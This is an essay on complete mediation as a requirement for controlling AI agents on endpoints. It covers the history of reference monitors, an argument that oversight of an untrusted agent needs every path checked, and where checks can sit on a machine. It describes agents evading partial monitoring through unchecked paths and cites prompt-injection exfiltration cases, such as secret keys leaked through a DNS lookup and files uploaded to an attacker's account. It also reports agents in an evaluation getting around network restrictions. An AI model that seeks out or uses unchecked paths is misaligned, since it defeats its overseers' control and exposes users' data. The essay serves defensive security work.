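# Complete mediation as a requirement for controlling AI agents on endpoints

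## The reference monitor and the meaning of complete mediation

Complete mediation is the computer security principle that every action a program takes on a protected resource must first pass a check of the program's authority, with no way around the check. Computer scientists developed the idea in the early 1970s for large machines that many people shared. It has come back into discussion with AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as files, a shell (the command line of an operating system) or a network. Many agents run on endpoints, the laptops, desktops and phones that people work on, rather than on the servers of the company that provides the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI now read and write files on a developer's machine, run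 shell commands, start further agents that work in parallel, fetch web pages, install third-party extensions and keep notes that outlast the session. By default they do all this with the full authority of the person who launched them. Overseeing such a program requires some point at which a bad action can be stopped, and it is not obvious that such a point exists for every action on a machine that belongs to its user.

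### The user who is already inside

The US Air Force had a version of this problem in 1972. It wanted people with different clearances, including some with none, to work at the same time on one computer that held information at several secrecy levels. The alternatives were separate machines or top clearances for everyone, and both were very expensive. A panel of specialists studied the problem from February to September, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported its findings.

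Until then, defence had mostly meant putting a barrier around the computer and its users, with guarded rooms, encrypted lines and the same clearance for everyone inside. Such a barrier does not stop what Anderson called the malicious user, who has legitimate access and can write and run arbitrary programs. Older machines had served one person at a time, so operators could keep jobs apart by hand. Shared machines held several people's programs and data in one memory, separated only by an operating system whose designers had planned for accidents, not attacks. Teams hired to break into these systems had succeeded every time. Anderson added that a failed attempt would have left the security of the system unknown.

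The technical cause lay in the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system. Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that the hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but the supervisor usually ran without that restriction because it needed access to everything. A user who found a flaw in the supervisor could therefore gain the same access. Anderson concluded that the defence had to sit in whatever controls the execution of programs, and that it had to limit each program to the references its user was entitled to make, even when the operating system was doing work on that user's behalf.

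An AI agent on an endpoint fits this description fairly closely. It has legitimate access because somebody installed it, and a coding agent is meant to write and run arbitrary programs. The comparison holds even if the agent has no bad intentions. The term "malicious user" appealed to Anderson partly because it made arguments about motive unnecessary, since a foreign spy and a disgruntled clerk pose the same technical problem. The same is true of an agent that blunders, one that obeys instructions planted in a web page, and one with harmful aims of its own.

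### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

The literature uses three terms to describe what a check should permit. A subject is anything that can make a request, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can act on, such as a file, a device, a region of memory, or another program. An access matrix is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) described a general version of the table, with rows for "domains" (sets of powers under which a process runs) instead of subjects.

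Suppose a user has asked an agent to edit a document, `draft.md`. The same laptop holds the user's bank records, `bank.csv`, and `rules.conf`, the file in which the system stores the matrix.

| | `draft.md` | `bank.csv` | `rules.conf` |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Agent | read, write | none | read |

The triple (s, o, r) represents a request by subject s to exercise right r over object o. If M(s, o) is the set of rights in the cell for s and o, the system should allow the request exactly when r is in M(s, o). The request (agent, `draft.md`, write) passes, but (agent, `bank.csv`, read) fails because the cell for the agent and `bank.csv` is empty.

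The third column shows why the matrix must also control changes to itself. If the agent also had write access to `rules.conf`, it could add "read" to its own cell under `bank.csv` and then open the bank records, and every step would be permitted. Lampson dealt with this by requiring specific rights, such as "owner" and "control", to change the matrix. Those rights can also be changed, so finding out whether a person can reach a file requires checking whether that person can change the file's permissions, then whether they can change who may change them, and so on.

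The table also works only if the system can distinguish the agent from the user. The operating system treats an agent running under the user's own account as the user, so the agent's row has no effect.

### Three requirements and their reasons

A table of authorised references needs a mechanism to enforce it. "Reference monitor" is Anderson's name for the concept of a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against the authorised ones. He called the hardware and software that implement the concept the "reference validation mechanism", though later writers often use "reference monitor" for both. Anderson set three requirements for the reference validation mechanism.

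The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because its decisions can't be trusted if a program can alter it. In the example above, write access to `rules.conf` would have been enough to alter it.

The system must invoke the reference monitor on every access. If it checks only most accesses, the rest are safe only when the program making them behaves well, and an adversary will look for the unchecked ones.

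It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson thought this requirement was as important as the other two because it lets people verify that those are met. Unless someone can show that the mechanism always runs and works correctly in all cases, there is no basis for calling the system secure, even if it is.

Li and colleagues applied the three requirements to the safeguards used with AI agents. Rules written into an agent's prompt, such as an instruction to stay inside one folder, meet none of them. The model may fail to follow the rule, and text from a web page can override the rule because it reaches the model through the same input. Nobody can verify in advance how the wording will affect the model. Checks outside the model can do better, but only on the paths they cover.

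Anderson stated explicitly that the concept assumes that the system has identified its users correctly, that physical security and protected communications are in place, and that the hardware works. The Air Force could reasonably expect to guard its computer rooms, but physical security is much harder to assume for a laptop that someone carries in a bag.

### Programs exempt from the check

Real systems nearly always exempt some programs from checking, either for speed or because the programs need wide access to do their jobs. Anderson did not forbid this, but he wrote that if checking stops for some group of programs, "those programs must be considered part of the security apparatus". They must then be tamper-proof and small enough to analyze completely, like the checking mechanism itself.

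An exempt program can reach the protected objects without being checked, so the security policy holds only if that program behaves correctly. The reference monitor's other two requirements are the ones that could justify assuming that it does. Every exemption therefore enlarges what security engineers now call the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy.

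Anderson's example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware checked user programs against a register that marked the limits of their memory, but for input and output a program had to call the GCOS supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. This arguably broke the rule of constant invocation. Counting GCOS itself as part of the mechanism would avoid that objection, but the mechanism would then fail the requirements that it be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse completely. Break-ins had already succeeded against it, and it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis.

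Under this clause, exempting an AI agent from checking, whether because it comes from a reputable company or because constant approval is tiresome, places the agent and the neural network that picks its actions inside the TCB. Researchers have verified small operating-system kernels, but no comparable analysis exists for the behaviour of a large language model. By Anderson's standard, an exempt agent therefore fails the test of analysability, regardless of its record so far. The same applies to an assistant that an operating-system maker builds in and exempts from the permission rules that bind other programs.

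### "Every access to every object"

Saltzer and Schroeder gave Anderson's second requirement its lasting name, complete mediation, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It is one of their eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They called it the main underpinning of a protection system when designers apply it systematically.

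Complete mediation covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. If an agent launches when a laptop boots, before the checking software has loaded, its first actions go unchecked. The same happens if the agent keeps running while that software restarts after a crash or an update. A test carried out only during normal running would miss both gaps.

The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, since otherwise it may check the request against the wrong row of the matrix. Lampson had already described a reliable method. In his idealised system, processes communicate only by messages, and the system puts the sender's number at the front of each. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45, 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The sender cannot control the first number, so it cannot pose as another process. Identification is often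 weaker with agents. Li and colleagues found that three coding agents, on resuming an earlier session, accepted stored text as the user's own words without verifying where it came from.

Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of storing the result of a check and reusing it, which designers do to save time. The system can then allow access that has since been withdrawn, unless it updates the stored result when permissions change. A file's owner may withdraw access while another program has the file open, and the system must then either stop the program mid-task or let it keep using information it no longer has a right to. With agents this problem arises daily, because people tire of approving actions one at a time and grant lasting permission instead. Li and colleagues note that a permission granted once continues to apply to later actions, which may be quite unlike the one the user had in mind.

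Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, however, that their design principles, including complete mediation, "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and designers should review the design until they have either accounted for the trouble or found it unimportant. Anyone who argues that an agent is unsafe because some access goes unchecked must therefore also show that the unchecked access matters.

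### An exact statement

"Every access to every object" suited a machine whose objects were files and memory. People who oversee agents usually care about effects, such as a deleted folder, a sent message or a payment. In those terms the property is this:

*For every protected effect, each path by which the agent could cause that effect passes the monitor before the effect occurs.*

Let E be the set of protected effects and P(e) the set of all paths by which the agent could cause effect e. Complete mediation holds when, for every e in E and every p in P(e), the monitor decides whether to allow p before e happens. A single path that avoids the monitor therefore violates complete mediation.

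Whether mediation is complete depends on what counts as the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a design in which an agent must supply a machine-checkable proof before each tool call. It defines the agent as every process that runs for it: the model, the code that drives the model, and anything either of them starts. Under a narrower definition, a script that the agent wrote and launched as a separate program would escape the rule. The paper also points out that the request that runs must be the one that passed the check. If the input can change in between, the system could run an action that was never approved.

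The word "could" covers every possible path, including those the agent has never used, so a thousand recorded actions that all went through the monitor do not establish complete mediation. Someone has to list the paths, and that list can be wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a checkpoint for agents' tool calls inside the kernel, or core, of an experimental operating system. An early version claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated". The author later built a tool to enumerate the paths, found that only 43 of 59 were mediated, and withdrew the claim. The paper still claims complete mediation for two defined sets of functions that agents can call, but reports that six paths through ordinary system calls remain open. This narrower claim is more informative than a percentage because it specifies which functions it covers.

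Complete mediation does not make a system safe by itself, since a monitor that approves everything satisfies the definition. Whether it is necessary for safety is less clear. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their other assumptions, isolation is sufficient for safety against any agent, where isolation means that the agent can act only through the check. They deny that isolation is strictly necessary, because an agent may keep direct access to a service if every effect it could produce there is harmless, however it behaves. For example, an agent could have direct access to a bank account that cannot pay out more than €50 a day, if the only worry is a larger loss. In many practical cases, though, a limit like the bank's seems to be a check on every action, so mediation has moved to the resource rather than disappeared.

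### Logging, least privilege, confinement and information flow

Four neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with complete mediation, and a product can offer any of them without it.

Logging records actions and can, at best, prompt a response afterward. If an agent deletes a folder of photographs, a perfect log will show the time, the command and the process responsible, but it won't restore the photographs. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that intercepts the requests coding agents make to the operating system's kernel, makes the same distinction. It defines mediation as evaluating a request before the kernel executes it, so that a denied operation never takes effect. Logs can still be useful, and Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a tactical plan, which its owners can replace once they know it has leaked. But they doubted that the method would work well in computers, where a clever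 intruder may be able to erase the record along with the other traces.

Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, says that each program should have only the rights it needs for its job. It governs which rights the matrix grants, while complete mediation requires every access to be checked against those rights. If an agent has full rights to all three files in the earlier example and a monitor checks and approves each request, mediation is complete but the agent has far too much privilege. Conversely, an agent may have rights only to `draft.md` but lack complete mediation because only its file-editing tool enforces that limit. Li and colleagues found something close to this in the three products they tested, where individual tools performed the checks and nothing enforced them across the whole process.

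Confinement is a harder goal. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a borrowed program from passing a customer's private data to the program's owner. Preventing all unauthorised access is not enough, because the program has the data legitimately and may have legitimate ways of communicating. For example, the owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the program can encode information in it. A strict format for bills limits the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much stronger measures. Lampson also described covert channels, which are not intended for communication at all, such as a program's effect on how fast the rest of the system runs.

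If the protected effects in the definition above are deletions or payments, listing every path to them is at least a reasonable goal. If they include any leak of information, the list must contain every covert channel, and Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify all of those in a system of even moderate complexity. He offered an easier alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage, which was to limit how much information a channel could carry. A claim of complete mediation over "data leaks" therefore deserves more suspicion than the same claim over file writes.

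Information-flow control aims to restrict where data goes after a program has received it. Suppose the user now lets the agent read `bank.csv` to answer a tax question, and shares `draft.md` with a colleague. The agent reads the bank balance and writes it into the draft. The monitor allows both accesses because the agent has the right to make each one, and the colleague learns the balance. No entry in a matrix of separate permissions forbids the combination. Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing control "putting strings on information", and cited ADEPT, a system that gave every output file the highest classification among the inputs its program had read. Under that rule, the draft would get the same label as the bank records, and the colleague could not open it. The colleague also could not open anything else the agent wrote in the same run, even if it didn't mention the balance.

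## Why oversight of an untrusted agent depends on mediation

Complete mediation is hard to achieve, and real systems seldom have it in full, so it matters whether overseeing an agent requires it. The question is central to AI control, which covers safety measures meant to keep working even if the model has harmful aims, but it also arises for agents without such aims.

### What four kinds of oversight need

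People use "oversight" for at least four activities: blocking an action, holding it for review, auditing it afterwards, and shutting the agent down. These activities have different requirements for enforcement points, the places in a system where software or a person can stop, hold or change a request before it takes effect.

To block an action, an enforcement point must receive the request before the action begins, have enough information to decide whether to allow it, and be able to refuse it.

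Holding a request adds a reviewer, either a person or another program. The enforcement point must suspend the request for as long as the reviewer takes, then release exactly the request the reviewer saw. The reviewer must also pay attention, and people tend to stop doing so when requests come often.

An audit needs a record that covers every path and that the agent can't alter, though it doesn't need the power to stop anything. Even a full record may not be enough. Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own agents, *How we contain Claude across products*, points out that when text from a tool has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

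Shutdown acts on the agent rather than on a single request. It requires control over every process the agent has started and every credential it holds, because a leftover script can keep having effects after the main program stops. In Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, Anthropic gives each session its own limited token, which an administrator can revoke without affecting the user's. Shutdown doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, and someone has to notice a problem before ordering it.

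Only blocking and holding can prevent a particular action, so the case for complete mediation rests mainly on them.

### The argument

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a clear recent statement of the position. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups hold that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it. With its implicit steps written out, the argument for mediation runs roughly as follows:

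Premise 1: Overseers must treat the model that chooses the agent's actions as untrusted.

Premise 2: A safeguard against an untrusted component must act from outside that component.

Premise 3: A safeguard outside the agent can act only on requests that reach it.

Premise 4: An agent that seeks to avoid checks will use an unchecked path if it knows of one.

Conclusion: Nobody can be assured that the agent won't cause a protected effect unless every path to that effect passes a check.

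The conclusion is about what an overseer can be assured of, and it does not predict what the agent will do. An agent with an unchecked path to someone's bank records may never open them, but an overseer who relies on that is trusting the agent, which premise 1 rules out.

Premise 4 covers only the paths the agent knows of, while the conclusion covers every path. To close this small gap, we have to add that overseers can't rely on the agent not knowing about a path.

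### Whether robust models would be enough

"Untrusted" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about how the model will behave, including whether it has bad aims or a hidden backdoor. Operating systems treat ordinary programs the same way, even those that have never done any harm.

Critics of premise 1 can argue that this caution is out of date because models have become very hard to manipulate. Most of the evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. According to Anthropic's May 2026 figures for a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the model's responses.

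Later models did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on one version of GPT-5.6. For instructions hidden in content, average rates across three versions ranged from 2.94% to 3.77%.

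The best evidence for the objection comes from outside the companies that make the models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that none of 140 valid multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 worked. The models still resisted after the experimenters removed protective wording from the prompts, which suggests that the resistance lies in the models themselves.

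But success rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes an experiment with seven agents and 1,024 browser tasks. Attacks with fixed wording succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of the tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise the wording over up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five. The fixed-wording test also ranked the agents incorrectly. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate on it, about a quarter of Sonnet 5's, but more than twice Sonnet 5's rate once the attacker adapted.

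These results are less alarming because the experiment did not include Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, and because attacks that tried to change something in an application, rather than distort an answer, succeeded much less often against the two strongest agents (7.90% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5). Still, a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence about new ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) similarly concludes that more capable models might remain vulnerable to attackers that improve along with them.

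*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that model-level defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness. It still gives two reasons why the model should not be the only barrier.

Natural language leaves the user's intent ambiguous. "Tidy up this folder" leaves unclear whether old tax returns are clutter. A more serious case arose in an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, when a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 trials, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, and better resistance to prompt injection in web pages would not have helped.

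The other reason is that models are fragile. A model can behave differently on two runs of the same task, and even one that always gives the same output for the same input can go wrong when an attacker changes the input slightly.

Conventional software has bugs too, so the more persuasive difference is in how software and models improve. If a policy is explicit and correctly enforced, narrowing the set of permitted actions never brings back an action the policy already excluded. Training a new model doesn't guarantee that it will refuse everything its predecessor refused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported prompt-injection evaluation, but that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated in tests of agent behaviour without the extra safeguards used in production.

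Injection tests measure a model's resistance to outsiders, but they don't show what it would do for reasons of its own, which also matters for AI control. The same system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what people want, as low. If that is right, it is a good reason to worry less, but the rating rests on evidence about the model's behaviour, which overseers should not depend on under premise 1.

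So the objection succeeds for some uses and not for others. Someone who wants an agent to summarise public web pages may reasonably rely on a robust model alone. The case for premise 1 gets stronger as a single failure becomes more harmful, because even a very low failure rate, estimated on past attacks, is then a poor substitute for a limit that holds whatever the model does.

### Acting from outside

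A safeguard that works only when the model cooperates will fail when the model does, so Premise 2 seems hard to deny. But a safeguard outside the agent can still be unreliable. A second model that reviews the agent's actions satisfies the premise, yet it has many of the same weaknesses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attacks tuned separately to a model and to its guard got past the two together. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to approve or refuse commands, stops about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours before they run. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach), not as a replacement for it.

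Premise 3 is close to a definition, though it has two apparent exceptions. The first is keeping the valuable thing away from the agent altogether. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak it, and no check has to examine any request. But something must block every path by which the agent could fetch the password, so this is still mediation, with a policy of always denying access.

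The second exception is a check on the model's output. Every action the agent takes begins there, and the check covers everything the model writes, but it can't cover what happens afterwards. For example, the model might write a script that looks harmless, and an hour later the script might read a file whose contents nobody had seen at the time of the check. Ciliberto and colleagues count such a script as part of the agent, so by their definition the output check has missed an action. Checks at other points will also have a gap between what they observe and what their policies are about, but the gap is especially wide here.

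### Random errors and deliberate evasion

The argument depends most on premise 4, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that 99% of an agent's ordinary actions go through a check, and that the check catches 90% of the bad actions that reach it. If the agent ignores the checks when choosing how to act, its bad actions are checked as often as its ordinary ones, and the system catches 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1%, of them. If the agent always uses the unchecked path for bad actions, the system catches none of them.

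More generally, let c be the share of ordinary actions that go through the check, d the share of bad actions reaching the check that it catches, and s the share of bad actions that the agent deliberately sends down an unchecked path. As long as such a path exists, the share of bad actions caught is (1 − s) × c × d. The table keeps d at 90%.

| Ordinary actions checked | Agent ignores the checks (s = 0) | Agent evades half the time (s = 0.5) | Agent always evades (s = 1) |
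|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.1% | 44.6% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 89.9% | 45.0% | 0% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

All the figures in the last row are the same because the agent has no unchecked path left to choose. Against an agent that ignores the checks, going from 99% to 100% coverage gains less than one percentage point, which would hardly justify much engineering. But against an agent that always evades them, the entire gain comes from reaching 100%, and going from 99% to 99.9% gains nothing unless it makes the remaining unchecked paths harder to find.

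Even the 90% at the bottom right is probably too high. A check's catch rate is an average over some collection of bad actions, and an agent trying to evade the check would choose the kind that the check tends to miss. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, similarly notes that if a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Complete mediation removes gaps in coverage but does not prevent the monitor from making wrong decisions.

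How much premise 4 matters in practice therefore depends on which of an agent's failures are random and which are strategic. Misreading a file name or choosing the wrong folder counts as random here, because the agent would make the same mistake whether or not a check was there. Partial coverage works well against such mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder classed systems with features of this sort as mistake prevention, and wrote that it would be an error to claim that they provide any security.

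Even if an agent has no strategy, an outside attacker can cause its failures strategically, by studying a product, finding a path that it doesn't check, and planting instructions that use that path. A model with harmful aims could find and use such a path by itself, although there is much less evidence about how often models have such aims.

An agent that is only trying to finish its task falls between these cases. Anthropic observes that less capable models are more likely to make obvious errors, while more capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Such an agent isn't trying to escape oversight, but if a check blocks one approach, it tries another, and the approaches that work will tend to be the unchecked ones. Persistence alone can therefore have much the same result as evasion. Suppose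 that a check never makes a mistake but 1% of the possible approaches avoid it. An agent that tries approaches at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one unchecked approach within 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100).

In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agents under evaluation got around network restrictions with no outside attacker directing them. They could do this because the restrictions covered direct connections but not requests that a shared service made on their behalf.

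An agent may never find an unchecked path, but relying on this conflicts with open design, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which says that a protection mechanism should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers. An agent that can search the web and read local files can usually read the documentation of the product it runs in. Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that people can audit it, which is good practice, but an agent could study it too. Defenders may know less than the agent about unchecked paths because, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, nobody notices unwanted paths during normal use, when nobody is trying to use them.

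### Harms that someone can undo

Suppose an agent is allowed to edit a folder of documents, and the system keeps every earlier version somewhere the agent can't reach. If the agent ruins a document, the owner can restore the previous version. Checking each edit in advance would add little, so the argument's conclusion is too strong for harms that can be undone this way.

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this idea as "compromise recording". Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers but has to damage the cabinet, and the next person to use it will see the damage. On a computer, a record of when each file was last used can serve a similar purpose if nobody can tamper with it and the owner sees it. However, a break-in to a computer usually leaves no physical damage.

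Their worry that an intruder could erase the record applies to agents too. Recovery depends on the log and the old versions, so an agent that can alter either can make a reversible harm permanent. Every path to the log and the old versions must therefore pass a check, even if the agent's other edits need none. Relying on recovery reduces the set of effects that require complete mediation, perhaps greatly, but some effects still require it.

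Recovery also has to come in time, and some harms can't be undone. Someone whose password leaks can change it if they discover the leak before anyone uses it, but someone whose medical record leaks has no comparable remedy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats when it assesses the company's internal use of its own models, and it describes monitoring after the fact separately from interventions that block actions.

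A more defensible conclusion is that assurance requires complete mediation of any effect that nobody could detect and undo in time, and of any effect on the means of detecting and undoing the rest. Ciliberto and colleagues pointed out that effects don't need mediation if they are harmless however the agent behaves.

### Eleven attacks on agents

Complete mediation may be necessary for assurance about serious effects but still far from sufficient. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents and marks which of five security principles each violated. Four of the principles are familiar from the older literature: complete mediation, least privilege, tamper resistance and secure information flow. The fifth, "human weak link", means that a design should allow for human mistakes.

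| Case | Harm | Principles marked as violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Private data leaked | Complete mediation, least privilege, information flow |
| DeepSeek | Attacker took over an account | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Attacker hijacked a terminal | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports | Agent's files became public | Least privilege, information flow |
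| Devin, secret leaks | Secrets leaked | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor AgentFlayer | Secrets and personal files leaked | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | Secret keys leaked | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | Attacker's commands ran | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal data leaked | Information flow, human weak link |
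| ChatGPT SpAIware | Conversations leaked | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | Attacker's commands ran | Tamper resistance, information flow |

The paper marks complete mediation in three of its eleven cases. It also names the principle in its written account of Cursor AgentFlayer, so four would be a fair count. Secure information flow appears in all eleven cases and least privilege in six.

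Of the eight cases not marked for mediation, five involved agents with more privilege than their tasks required. For example, Devin's tool for making a local service public could expose any port, though it needed only a few. In two others, something the system trusted could be changed. Amp's agent could edit the settings file that decided which commands ran automatically, the same weakness as write access to `rules.conf` in the earlier example. In the remaining case, ChatGPT Operator, a site the attacker controlled could receive personal data from a site where the user had logged in. According to the paper, asking the user to confirm every step would have been a poor remedy because users may lack the expertise or patience.

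These counts are weak evidence because the researchers chose the cases as representative examples, not as a random sample, and the categories leave room for judgement. For example, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly exempted one such command. The paper classifies this under least privilege and information flow, while Anderson might have called it an unchecked path. All eleven attacks also came from an outside attacker, so the table provides no direct evidence about agents with harmful aims of their own.

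It does support the more modest point that a check on every path needs a good rule to apply. Writing that rule is difficult when the task is stated in ordinary language and changes as the agent works, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as an open research problem.

Claude Cowork's network traffic passed through a check that allowed connections only to approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that planted instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The check examined the upload and approved it because its rule covered only the destination. Anthropic then added a check inside the agent's virtual machine that also requires the session's own credentials. This stricter check works only if all the agent's traffic to the service passes through it.

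## Where a check can sit on an endpoint and what it can see

Where a check sits largely determines whether an agent's traffic can avoid it and how much information it receives about each request. A check can sit in four main places on an endpoint: a gateway for tool calls, kernel hooks on system calls, the boundary of a virtual machine, or a network proxy for outgoing traffic. The checks that are hardest to avoid tend to receive the least meaningful information.

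Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a folder of forty invoices. The agent writes a short Python script, `summarise.py`, and runs it from the shell. The script opens each invoice, adds up the totals, writes `summary.txt`, and opens an encrypted connection to a server. It may be fetching exchange rates for invoices in dollars, or it may be sending the suppliers' bank details to a stranger because one invoice contained planted instructions. A useful check would allow the request for exchange rates and block the transfer of bank details.

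### Four positions for a check

A gateway for tool calls is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools, in which each request names a tool and its arguments. A request to a mail tool looks something like "send this text to this address", so a rule about recipients is easy to write. When the agent runs the invoice script, the gateway receives a single request to run `python3 summarise.py`. It may have received an earlier request to write the script and could inspect the code, but it has no record of what the script does when it runs. If the agent runs the script from a built-in shell that bypasses the gateway, the gateway doesn't receive the run request either.

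The gateway is unavoidable only if the agent has no other way to act, which means no shell, no direct access to files or the network, and no credentials it could use to call a service directly. An agent that books meetings might work under those conditions. A coding agent needs a shell to be much use, so something beneath the gateway has to confine whatever the shell starts.

Hooks in the kernel work at that lower level. To open a file or send network traffic, a program has to ask the kernel through a request called a system call. A hook is a point where the kernel runs extra code before it carries out the request. Hooks would record the start of Python, forty requests to open invoices, one to create `summary.txt`, and one to connect to a numerical address, even though the agent wrote the script itself. But the hooks don't receive the content of the connection in readable form, because the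 script encrypts it before handing it to the kernel.

The hooks are unavoidable only if they cover every process the agent starts and the agent can neither remove them nor get an unmonitored process to act for it. For example, if a database server was already running on the laptop, hooks on the agent's processes won't record the files that the server changes at the agent's request. Some mechanisms also move data without the usual read and write calls. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) name two on Linux in *Tether*: shared memory and io_uring, an interface through which programs queue operations for the kernel. Their monitor for coding agents blocks both.

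A virtual machine runs a second operating system, with its own kernel, inside the first. The guest system reaches the outside world through a few channels, and a monitor on the host can check each one. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes a monitor with one channel for files, one for the network, and one for the terminal where the user gives the task. The monitor would receive the reads from the invoice folder, the new summary and the outgoing request. It has no record of temporary files or processes inside the guest, but these matter less because they can affect the user only through one of the channels.

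The agent can't avoid the boundary if those channels are the only ones and the host and monitor work correctly. Hempel and colleagues also assume that the model provider doesn't help the attacker. They need this assumption because an agent with a remote model has to send the model whatever the agent reads, so Kairos decrypts and logs traffic to the provider but always lets it through. The attack on Claude Cowork used a similar opening without help from anyone at the provider. The assumption therefore seems too weak, and a monitor of this kind also needs a credential check like the one Anthropic added.

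The last position, an egress proxy, makes outgoing connections on a program's behalf. It normally receives the name of the destination. If the endpoint trusts a certificate that the proxy controls, the proxy can also decrypt each request, inspect it and encrypt it again. Engineers call this TLS termination, after TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. The proxy could then see the script's whole request, whether it contained a currency code or a list of bank details. It could not see which files the script had read or stop the script from deleting the invoices.

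A firewall has to block every other way out, including some that hardly look like connections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on Claude Code in which `ping`, a command that tests whether a server responds, was wrongly exempted from approval. Planted instructions made the agent put secret keys into the server's name. Before contacting the server, the computer had to look up its address, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker. A proxy that handled only web traffic would not have received the lookup.

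The same paper allows several enforcement points to form one reference monitor, as long as together they cover every security-relevant action. *AgentBouncer* combines kernel hooks with a proxy so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. The hooks refuse every connection except those to the proxy or to the machine itself, which makes the proxy unavoidable. The proxy can see the web address and content, which the hooks can't.

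### The semantic gap

People write policies about actions such as leaking bank details, but an enforcement point receives file reads and network connections. Security engineers call this difference the semantic gap.

The gap limits what any check can achieve. If everything the monitor observes is the same for an acceptable behaviour and a forbidden one, it must treat them alike, so it will either block the first or allow the second, whatever its rules. For example, a monitor that relies only on kernel hooks might be unable to distinguish fetching exchange rates from uploading bank details. Both could appear as forty file reads followed by an encrypted connection. The IP address may not help, because large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from one address.

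One remedy is to observe more, as a decrypting proxy does, and another is to record more history, so that f(x) includes the agent's earlier actions. Sistla and colleagues give an example in which an agent uploads a harmless file, `report.txt`, to an outside site, then copies a confidential inventory over it and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor that checks each command separately can't distinguish them. Tether keeps a sensitivity label for every file and passes it on when data moves, so the copy makes `report.txt` sensitive and the monitor refuses the second upload.

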